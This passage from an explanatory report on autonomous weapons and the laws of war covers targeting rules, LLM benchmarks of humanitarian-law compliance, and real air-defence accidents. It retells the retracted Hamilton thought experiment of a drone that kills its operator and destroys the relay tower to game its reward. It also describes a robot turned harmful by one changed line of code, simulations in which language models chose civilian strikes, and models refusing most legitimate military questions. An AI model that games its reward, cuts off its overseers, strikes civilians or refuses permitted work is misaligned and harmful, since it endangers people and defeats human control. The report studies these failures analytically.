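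The law also prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could violate this prohibition. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, the newsletter writer geopolemic argues that a drone that selects its own target must itself check that the person is not hors de combat, because its operators could not do this at launch. This seems right for a weapon that targets people, but the problem hardly arises for one used only against incoming missiles.

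### The farmer, the child and the medic

In one of UNIDIR's scenarios, sensors in a forest detect a group carrying unidentified long objects along a trail near isolated settlements as night approaches. A better camera might distinguish rifles from farm tools, but it could not show why someone has a rifle. If 50 insurgents and 200 farmers in a district carry rifles, a weapon that targets anyone with a rifle would select a farmer four times out of five, even if it detected rifles perfectly.

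A rule this loose could make the whole attack unlawful, not only the killing of a particular farmer. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats this ban as the most important part of Article 51 for autonomous weapons.

UNIDIR's two conflicts also show how a rule can fail when an army reuses it in the next war. Alpha first fights Beta's uniformed army and later fights insurgents who live among the population, partly in the same districts. A rule such as "armed adult on this road" might work fairly well on a front line that civilians have left, but the same software could be disastrous on the same road after families return.

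Insurgents can also make a proxy drift on purpose. In another scenario, they plant roadside bombs while posing as repair crews and change their methods when they see how Alpha responds. Suppose a weapon attacks anyone who digs beside the road and leaves something in the hole. Once the insurgents discover this, they will hide their bombs another way, but the real repair crews will keep digging. Civilians then make up a growing share of the people the proxy selects, because only the insurgents have learned to avoid it.

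Programmers might try to make the weapon identify targets by the danger they pose instead of by their appearance. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how a weapon would measure an "immediate threat" when a convoy passes soldiers and civilian cars on the same road. Under a rule based on distance and speed, a father running towards his child would also count as a threat.

The example of the armed child shows why programmers must know whether a rule is meant to reflect the law or the commander's intent. Additional Protocol I obliges states to do everything feasible to keep children under 15 out of the fighting, but it does not make a child who fights immune from attack. The weapon in the table may therefore be following a lawful rule that its commander does not want. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes how a girl of about five or six scouted his team's position in Afghanistan for the Taliban.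 She was arguably taking part in the fighting, yet nobody on the team suggested shooting her. The soldiers took that restraint for granted, but a programmer who consulted only the law would leave it out.

The medic's emblem is itself a proxy, because medics are protected for their work and the cross or crescent only helps others recognise them. One of UNIDIR's questions is whether developers have trained the weapon on the emblem used locally. Better training would save the medic in the table, but not one whose coat covers the emblem. The exception would also protect an enemy fighter who wears the emblem as a disguise, which is a war crime if he uses the disguise to kill.

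### The bridge and the human shields

In UNIDIR's scenario, a convoy approaches a canal bridge in poor light. It includes two armoured vehicles, two military lorries and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which carries special munitions or air-defence parts. Alpha does not know which one. Civilian cars use the same road, and beyond the bridge the convoy will enter a more populated area.

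A limit of three civilian vehicles is a poor measure of harm because it does not account for how many people are inside. Counting people would help, but like the casualty limits described earlier, it would leave out how much the attack achieves. If Alpha waits, it may have to attack on a busier road, or the convoy may escape. A rule based only on the vehicles near the bridge at one moment does not account for those possibilities.

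If the target is the bridge itself, its military value depends on the enemy's plans, which a camera cannot show, and the damage may cut villages off from a hospital for months. Whether a bridge or other object has become military through its purpose or use depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues", as the ICRC puts it, which are hard to capture in a general target profile.

Each of the table's two rules on human shields seems reasonable alone. If the ban on attacking near civilians has priority, an enemy can protect every launcher by forcing a family to stand beside it, but if the order to destroy launchers has priority, the weapon fires even when the family is there. Article 51 rules out both results. It forbids using civilians as shields, but an enemy's violation does not release the attacker from its own duties towards those civilians. People forced to act as shields therefore count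 as civilians in the proportionality judgment. Lawyers disagree about volunteers, and camera images do not reliably show who is there by choice.

Programmers can make the conflict less dangerous by having the weapon hold fire and refer the decision to a person. This is a sensible default, but it gives the enemy a reason to use human shields, and the weapon can't reach anyone if jamming has cut the link.

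### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that hunted anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying the sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

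No such simulation took place. Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and had described a "thought experiment" that came from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running the simulation, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published the correction in a notice on June 2, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, or of how often one would.

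A badly chosen score could lead a drone to kill its own operator. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth ten points, and the operator refuses permission to attack three. An obedient drone scores 70. One that kills the operator and destroys every site scores 100, or 80 if there is a 20-point penalty for the killing, which is still more than 70. A 50-point penalty makes obedience score higher than killing the operator. But if there is no penalty for destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders, a drone that does so and then destroys every site scores 100. Each penalty corrects one omission in the scoring, and the program can then exploit another.

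This result depends on several assumptions. The drone must earn points for attacks that the operator has not approved, and it must be able to fire at things other than missile sites. During training, it must also try attacking the operator or the tower often enough to learn that doing so raises its score. Most importantly, it must treat the lack of a reply as permission. If every attack needs the operator's approval, the drone can't earn more points after killing the operator. The War Zone asked how the drone could have fired without human approval, and why its designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces rather than block them.

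Hamilton maintained that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that a drone killing its operator was a plausible outcome. He is right that a program can exploit a loophole in its reward. In 2016, OpenAI reported that a program trained on a boat-racing game had learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Hamilton's story doesn't show that an army would combine all the necessary assumptions in a real weapon, but a weapon could plausibly treat silence as permission to attack, as a drone does if it is built to keep selecting targets after jamming. Rewarding only approved attacks would remove the incentive to kill the operator, but it might create a new incentive to show the operator misleading evidence.

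### One changed line of code

A rule may also be wrong because somebody changed it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much work it takes to turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. They put two 60-centimetre humanoid robots in a small arena with two marked positions that served as buttons, one for a reward and the other for a penalty. One robot played a human who walked towards a button without knowing which was correct, and the other was an assistant that did know.

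About once a second, the assistant's "ethical layer" considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action and scored the results. The score for either robot was

*q* = 1 / [1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25))]

where *d* is that robot's predicted final distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away. The helpful assistant chose the action with the highest score for the "human". When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

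Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code. When the assistant used its own score instead of the "human's", it walked to the correct button itself and ignored what the "human" wanted. When they put a minus sign in front of the "human's" score, the best outcome became the worst. The assistant pointed the "human" away from the correct button, and did nothing if the "human" was already making a mistake. The code for predicting and influencing the "human" was the same in all three versions.

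A weapon that stores the locations of hospitals so that it can avoid them could use the same list to attack them. Similarly, a search for the bomb release point that would kill the fewest civilians could find the one that would kill the most if someone replaced a minimum with a maximum in the code. This failure would be interference if an intruder changed the code, a malfunction if a programmer mistyped an approved formula, and a mis-specified rule if the approved formula was itself wrong. The weapon would behave the same way in each case, so investigators would need the approved design and a record of every change to tell which had happened.

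The experiment shows how easy the change is for someone with full access to the code, but it did not test how hard that access is to get. The conditions were also favourable, since an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions and the "human" always believed the assistant. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield called the ease of the transformation "hardly surprising".

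Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that, without legislation, developing ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse. That conclusion is less convincing for weapons, which can already kill civilians without any ethical software. The added danger comes from the information the software holds about civilians and how to affect them, so designers should include only as much of that information as the software needs.

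As a defence, a robot could check its rules against a secure server and shut down if they do not match. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that this would stop a determined hacker or a designer who wanted an unethical robot. An enemy could also disable a weapon that relied on this check by jamming its connection to the server. Checking a digital signature on board would avoid that problem but, as with software updates, would not stop an authorised insider.

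### Would strict limits be enough?

Most of the hard cases involve a human target or civilians nearby. An army could therefore avoid many failures by restricting where, when and against what a weapon may act, instead of writing a better rule for every case. The ICRC reports that armies already use most autonomous weapons this way. The weapons are usually aimed at missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. The ICRC wants to make such limits binding, but one of its officials told Al-Monitor (2026) that it was not seeking a ban on every autonomous weapon.

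Limiting a weapon to objects that are military by nature would stop it from targeting the farmer, the child, the medic or a soldier surrendering on foot. Excluding places where civilians are present would also prevent attacks on the shared bridge and the human shields.

Limits on time and area reinforce each other. Suppose civilians unexpectedly enter each square kilometre once every ten hours on average, independently of what happens elsewhere. If a weapon is active for ten minutes in one square kilometre, the chance that civilians will enter during that time is about 1.7%. Over three hours the chance is 26%, and over three hours in ten square kilometres it is 95%. A commander can realistically foresee the possible strikes in the first case but hardly in the last.

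These limits are also rules, and an army can get them wrong. "No civilians present" requires someone to check, and in UNIDIR's scenarios civilians keep using the roads despite official warnings. Spoofing can move the permitted area to the wrong place. A tank is still military by nature when its crew is trying to surrender, so limiting attacks to such targets would not protect the crew. Fatal mistakes happen even in air defence against missiles. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

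Strict limits would still prevent most of the failures in the table, mainly by ruling out the missions in which they occur. Few of UNIDIR's land scenarios would meet a requirement that no civilians be present. An army that accepted the limits would have to give up autonomous attacks on insurgents in towns and on many convoys that share roads with civilian traffic. Giving up these missions would be a real military disadvantage, but they are also the ones for which programmers have the least idea what rules to write.

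## How language models apply the laws of war in tests

A large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text, can take orders in ordinary language, so nobody has to turn "excessive" into a formula first. This may avoid the need to write machine rules for cases such as shared bridges and surrendering soldiers, but an LLM can still propose an unlawful attack. If it does, an investigator has no written rule to check. Testing is the main way to find out how an LLM applies the law.

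### Advising a commander and firing a weapon

Armed forces want LLMs mainly because planning is slow. A headquarters has to combine intelligence reports, draft several possible operations and work out how the enemy might respond to each. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute describes Thunderforge, an American project begun in 2025 to speed this up. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building software for it that drafts plans and orders and tests them in automated wargames. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that LLM agents suit such work because they can turn a commander's intent into a series of tasks and keep revising those tasks as data arrive. The risk is that the software then does some of the interpreting that officers used to do.

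Researchers have mostly tested LLMs as planners, not as weapon controllers. An officer can reject an LLM adviser's proposal to bomb a hospital, but if the LLM controls the weapon, nobody checks its choice before the bomb falls. Only the second arrangement is an autonomous weapon under the American directive. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon was partly about this boundary, but Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) points out that the company did not deny that fully autonomous weapons could be useful.

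### Ninety simulated crises

Drinkall's simulation starts with a fictional country, Oceana, launching a surprise attack on its neighbour. Six countries then act for 14 days, and the same model plays all six. Each day a country can send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions are strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations and ports, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. The list describes the results of strikes, and the entry for a refugee camp mentions "extensive civilian harm".

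GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each went through 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Two of the four measures count the strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets per simulation. The other two use a fixed number of deaths for each type of civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Drinkall calculated these numbers from some of the deadliest comparable attacks of the past decade. One measure is the average over all such strikes, and the other is the average of the highest value from each simulation.

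| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average deaths per strike, days 1–4 | Average deaths per strike, days 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes is statistically clear. LLaMA also accepted more harm than GPT-4o on both casualty measures. The region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes. The number of dual-use strikes is a poor measure of legality, because such strikes can be lawful.

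Civilian strikes were less common than the share of simulations with at least one suggests. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days would take 252 actions, of which LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes would be 1.4%. A program choosing at random would have made about 43. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, even though the laws of war do not appear in the prompts that Drinkall prints. But the strikes were clustered, with an average of about five in the simulations that had any.

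The models struck civilians on 2.5% of the first four days and 25.3% of the last five. LLaMA did so on 47.3% of the last five. Across all three models, the average number of deaths per strike rose from 16.5 to 27.7. Because each type of target has a fixed number of deaths, the models must have shifted toward deadlier types.

The reason is unclear. As the days pass, the model has a longer record of strikes to react to or imitate, and all the strikes after the opening attack came from copies of itself. A single adviser working with human officers would not be in that position. Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often officers would have chosen civilian targets from the same list.

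### WARBENCH

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, used an open question instead of a list. They took 136 battles from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to write their own plans. Military law experts turned the legal principles into checklists, and three LLMs applied the checklists to the answers. Two formulas summarise the results:

Compliance score = compliant decisions / total opportunities to comply

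Identification rate = constraints correctly mentioned / total applicable constraints

Suppose a scenario has two legal constraints, a nearby hospital and a ban on a particular weapon. A plan that respects both but mentions only the hospital has a compliance score of 100% and an identification rate of 50%.

| Model | Type | Compliance | Identification | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
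| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85.0% | 82.5% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large open | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large open | 79.0% | 75.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Large open | 75.6% | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small | 38.5% | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small | 35.0% | 28.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% |

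The small models, the kind that might fit on a weapon, failed to comply between 61.5% and 69% of the time. They often ordered strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. The closed models' violations were subtler, such as misjudging proportionality when several objectives competed. Disproportionate force was the most common violation overall, at 38%, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27%.

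Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to notice that it applies. Models that score higher on noticing the law also tend to score higher on following it, but stronger models tend to do better at everything, so this is weak evidence about the cause. The evidence would be stronger if the same model broke more rules in the scenarios where it had failed to mention them.

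The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. In a trial on 27 cases, Claude and GPT each disagreed with human experts about 7% of the time, which is close to the 8% of decisions in which Claude failed to comply. Differences of a few points between the best models therefore mean little. The 37-point gap between the worst large model and the best small one is much too big to be explained by judging errors.

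### Compression, missing facts and written reasoning

Storing a model's weights less precisely lets it fit on a smaller computer. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with three billion weights from about 6 gigabytes to 1.5. Li and colleagues tried this on the three small models, and compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 35% to 12% for Phi-3 Mini and from 38.5% to 14.5% for Qwen3.5-4B. Some of this drop may come from plans too muddled to count as lawful, since the models' tactical scores also fell, though by a smaller proportion. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, against a target of five. Li and colleagues did not compress the large models, so these results don't show how compression would affect their compliance.

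The researchers also removed or falsified parts of the scenarios. Claude's score for tactical quality, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40% of the information missing and to 0.52 with 60% missing. When 40% of the information was contradictory instead, the score fell to 0.48. Planting false reports in an army's network could therefore do more damage than deleting true ones. The models seldom became more cautious. When facts about terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers.

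The tactical score covers targets, forces, timing and the protection of one's own troops, but not compliance with the law. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much missing information increases the number of violations, although a model can hardly take precautions around a hospital that its briefing doesn't mention.

Five of the models could write out their reasoning before answering. Doing so raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Violations fell by 26% to 31% for the four large models, but by only 6% for Qwen3.5-4B. In the written reasoning, models often checked whether a target was protected before they chose it. Li and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computation, in which the prompt tells the model to list three legal constraints first, but they don't report testing it separately. Drinkall's simulation limited its models to fewer than 30 words of reasoning,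 which may have made their choices worse.

### Knowledge, willingness or wording?

GPT-4o's results depend heavily on the kind of test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules, and GPT-4o tied for the best result, with 95.4% correct. One question asks what limits an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restates the proportionality rule. No question requires a model to decide whether a particular attack is excessive when the facts are uncertain. Some questions have little to do with combat, such as one about senior officers' financial disclosures.

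In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested whether eight models would refuse requests that openly violate customary IHL. They wrote 322 such requests, such as asking how to terrorise a population into submission. The models refused between 88.8% and 100% of them. GPT-4o refused 98.8%, but it chose civilian strikes in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because both error rates are about 1%. Answering 1.2% of unlawful requests means four answers out of 322, and 1.5 civilian strikes out of 252 possible actions in Drinkall's simulation is 0.6%. That rate looks excellent on a list of separate questions, but the errors add up to an alarming number over a whole campaign. An army planning to use a model for thousands of decisions should give more weight to that total.

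Refusing is also a poor substitute for legal judgment. A model that refused every military question would score 100% on Mavi and colleagues' test. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models refused 221 questions that US Army veterans considered legitimate. GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 98.2% and DeepSeek R1 25.8%. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates don't describe ordinary military use, but they do show that a model can refuse without distinguishing lawful requests from unlawful ones.

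In WARBENCH, all three closed models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues call refusals "completely decoupled" from compliance with the laws of war. The regional pattern supports this claim, but "completely" is too strong, because the small models refused least and broke the most rules.

The wording of the prompt probably explains some of the differences between tests. WARBENCH's sample prompt includes an instruction to address IHL and proportionality, whereas Drinkall's printed prompts have no such reminder. In a separate experiment, Mavi and colleagues added instructions naming the acts that the law prohibits. The share of requests that GPT-4o refused with an explanation rose from 36% to 92%, but the change was in how the model explained itself, not in how often it refused. A direct test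 of the prompt's effect would run the same battle with and without a reminder of the law, and with different lists of actions.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) changes the wording differently, by swapping the attacker's and victim's countries. In one example, a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a single militant kills 106 civilians. The model called the strike a severe violation of IHL both when Saudi Arabia bombed Yemenis and when the roles were reversed, but when Yemen was the attacker, it also questioned whether the scenario was realistic.

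Reminding a model of the laws of war does not guarantee a lawful plan. WARBENCH's sample scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels hold a six-storey building beside a maternity hospital that shelters more than 800 people. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan discussed proportionality and barred tanks from firing explosive shells at the building, in case it collapsed on to the hospital. But the plan also had snipers shoot fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that the explosions could cause the mass casualties the plan was supposed to avoid. The plan would still have passed a check that looked only for mentions of the right rules. *IFPV* (2026) proposes running a model's plans through a detailed combat simulation, which might catch such a mistake if the simulation includes the patients.

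Another remedy, which Johns and colleagues recommend, is a separate program that checks a planner's output and refers doubtful cases to a person. WARBENCH gives some idea of how well this would work, because it tested five LLMs as judges. With the experts' checklists, the LLMs agreed with human experts in 88.9% of cases on average. Without the checklists, agreement fell to 71.1%, and the LLMs wrongly judged 20% of the lawful decisions unlawful. A good checker therefore still seems to need lawyers to define violations in advance, a task that LLMs had seemed to make unnecessary.

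### What depends on the size of the model

The biggest effect in WARBENCH is the difference between small and large models, which matters because a jammed drone has to rely on whatever model fits on board. The Russian drones that apparently choose their own targets reportedly use image recognition, not LLMs, so this problem applies to possible future drones that run LLMs.

Size seems to matter less for knowing the rules than for applying them. In Johns and colleagues' quiz, models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 81% and 91%. The comparison is rough, because those models are about twice as large as WARBENCH's small ones and guessing among three answers would score 33%. Newer small models may be slow to catch up with larger ones. Qwen3.5-4B, from 2026, complied only 7.5 percentage points more often than Llama-3.2-3B, from 2024.

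The results for large models will go out of date sooner. None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026, which probably break fewer rules than GPT-4o or LLaMA-3.1 did. Larger size helps less against bad information, since contradictory reports sharply reduced the tactical scores of all nine models in WARBENCH. Drinkall argues that an army choosing a model is choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over reliance*, warn that states may rely too much on industry to make military AI lawful by design.

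*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) comes closest to testing a model that fires a weapon. In a simulation, three models that can interpret images decided which flying objects to attack, planning every three or five seconds. On average, 70% of the objects were hostile drones, 15% were birds and 15% were civilian drones. Across 240 games the models attacked at most one bird, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more. Both kinds of drone were quadcopters, and even the strongest models could not reliably tell them apart, so better knowledge of the law would not have prevented these mistakes.

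## Real accidents: finding the cause and who is responsible

Mistaking one flying object for another, an error also seen in simulations, has killed people in real wars. The best-documented cases involve air-defence systems, which armies and navies automated long before they had armed drones. The crews could testify afterwards, and some of their computers kept records.

### The Tornado that fitted a missile's profile

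On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile destroyed it, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by computer. The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence.

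The Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado because its rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles was badly specified. The rule relied partly on flight path, and its criteria were broad enough to cover the many missile types available worldwide, so a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer apparently applied its criteria correctly, so repairing the Patriot would not have saved the crew.

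There was also a malfunction in the Tornado. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground unit sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Patriot battery queried the Tornado and got no reply. A reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented the attack. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. It found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. If the power failure disabled both modes, loading the codes would have made no difference.

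Under Patriot's criteria, the lack of a reply was a sign of a hostile missile, which is reasonable only if friendly transponders almost always work. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those were two of the American batteries' 11 engagements.

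The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

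*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the causes.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but kept the launchers on standby. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The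 director had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The false track was a malfunction. Despite the word "interference", Hawley gives no sign that an enemy caused it. The launch followed the design, because a ready launcher in automatic mode is supposed to fire at an incoming missile. But the director meant something different by "ready", so this part of the accident was a mis-specified rule, a human error, or both.

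The Army's board of inquiry treated the accident as human error. It recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and based on hindsight. He is not a neutral judge, because he had warned colleagues in 1992 against relying on automatic mode, without success. But his earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), supports him. It describes a series of tests in which Patriot had already misclassified aircraft and missiles, a problem that software upgrades did not fully fix and that crews did not learn about in training. The Army board itself called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

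### A sheared pin in South Africa

On October 12, 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at a South African Army training centre in Lohatla. The gun was one of eight standing 20 metres apart in a line, on these soldiers' first day of training with live ammunition, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Technicians had just finished repairing it. When it fired, it swung 90 degrees to the left, along the line.

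A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a break in the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

This was a malfunction, and the gun had not selected anyone as a target. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police also ruled out a software fault and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disagreed about negligence. He said that, on the information he had, the crew's gun lacked its end-stops, which would have kept it within a set arc and cut off its power. If he was right, a broken pin made the gun turn, but it could turn far enough to kill people only because somebody had left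 off the end-stops. The public cannot easily check this. Press accounts differ even on the length of the burst, from an eighth of a second to two seconds, and an opposition party was still calling for the full report to be released after a later defence minister confirmed that the report was complete (Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*).

### The Vincennes: good data, wrong conclusion

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval air-defence system. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

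The ship's data tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily, but a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. A senior officer passed this on without looking at the display in front of him. The captain fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away and above 13,000 feet. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Investigators suspected "scenario fulfilment", the bias under stress that Arkin hopes machines will avoid.

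Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, attributes more of the accident to the equipment. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched it to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. The equipment that read transponder signals could also mislead its operator, who had to move its search area by hand to follow an aircraft. It may therefore have picked up a military signal from another plane after the airliner had moved on. If Cox is right, the equipment "worked as designed", but the design was partly at fault.

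None of the three kinds of failure fully explains this case, because people chose to fire after misreading their own system. Unlike the Patriot crew, who trusted a computer that was wrong, the *Vincennes* crew believed each other over a computer that was mostly right. The commander of another American ship nearby, USS *Sides*, did trust the technology too much. He had correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner but did not say so, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

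### Accidents in 2026

The best-documented recent accident involving a weapon that apparently chose its own target happened in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, when a Russian drone killed three people. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The crash looks like a malfunction, unless the drone was not designed to avoid buildings.

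But the operators had sent an experimental weapon to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, so "malfunction" is a poor description of why these people died. If the weapon had worked, it might have killed more people. Unless the station was a military objective, the attack was unlawful whether or not the drone hit the wall. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, as Meduza reported, so the attack was also part of a test programme.

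In September 2026, an Israeli army drone exploded and killed two soldiers. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* relayed a report that drones of this type had failed to detonate at least seven times, and that three had exploded in 2025 while soldiers were examining them. Those earlier failures suggest a malfunction, but there is no public evidence that the drone was autonomous.

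### How investigators could find the cause

To distinguish a hack from a malfunction or a wrong rule, investigators need the weapon's software and the approved version to compare it with. They also need the target profile and mission limits loaded before launch, the sensor data, every command the weapon received, and its maintenance history. They can then run the approved version on the recorded data and see whether it makes the same attack.

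| Finding | Likely cause | What could mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's software differs from the approved version | Tampering or an unauthorised update | The difference may have nothing to do with the attack |
| The software matches, but the clean copy does not attack | Malfunction in that weapon | An intruder may have altered the log |
| The clean copy attacks, but the recorded data were false | Spoofing or a faulty sensor | Both can produce data that look normal |
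| The clean copy attacks, and the recorded data were accurate | A wrong rule or a recognition error | A hidden trigger in the approved software would look the same |

The clean copy would probably have classified the Tornado as a missile too, because the plane's flight path and lack of a reply met the criteria. In the F/A-18 case, the copy would also have fired at the false track, so investigators would have had to find out where the track came from. Radar data from other units could show that no missile was there, and recordings of radio signals might show whether an enemy had caused the false track. For the South African gun, the most useful evidence was mechanical, and evidence from the other 47 guns helped show that the broken pin was not a freak event.

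Investigators also need records to check what witnesses say. Several sailors on the *Vincennes* testified that the airliner was descending, and the ship's report after the attack said the same, but the ship's tapes showed that it was not. Although the Patriot incidents involved computers and surviving crews, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish their exact causes.

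Finding the cause of an accident depends as much on cooperation as on equipment. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witnesses from both countries, and the British board acknowledged that it could not have built such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. After the *Vincennes* attack, the United States had the ship's tapes, but American investigators could not get the wreckage or the airliner's flight recorder, for which Iran was the most likely source.

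### Why a one-way drone may leave no record

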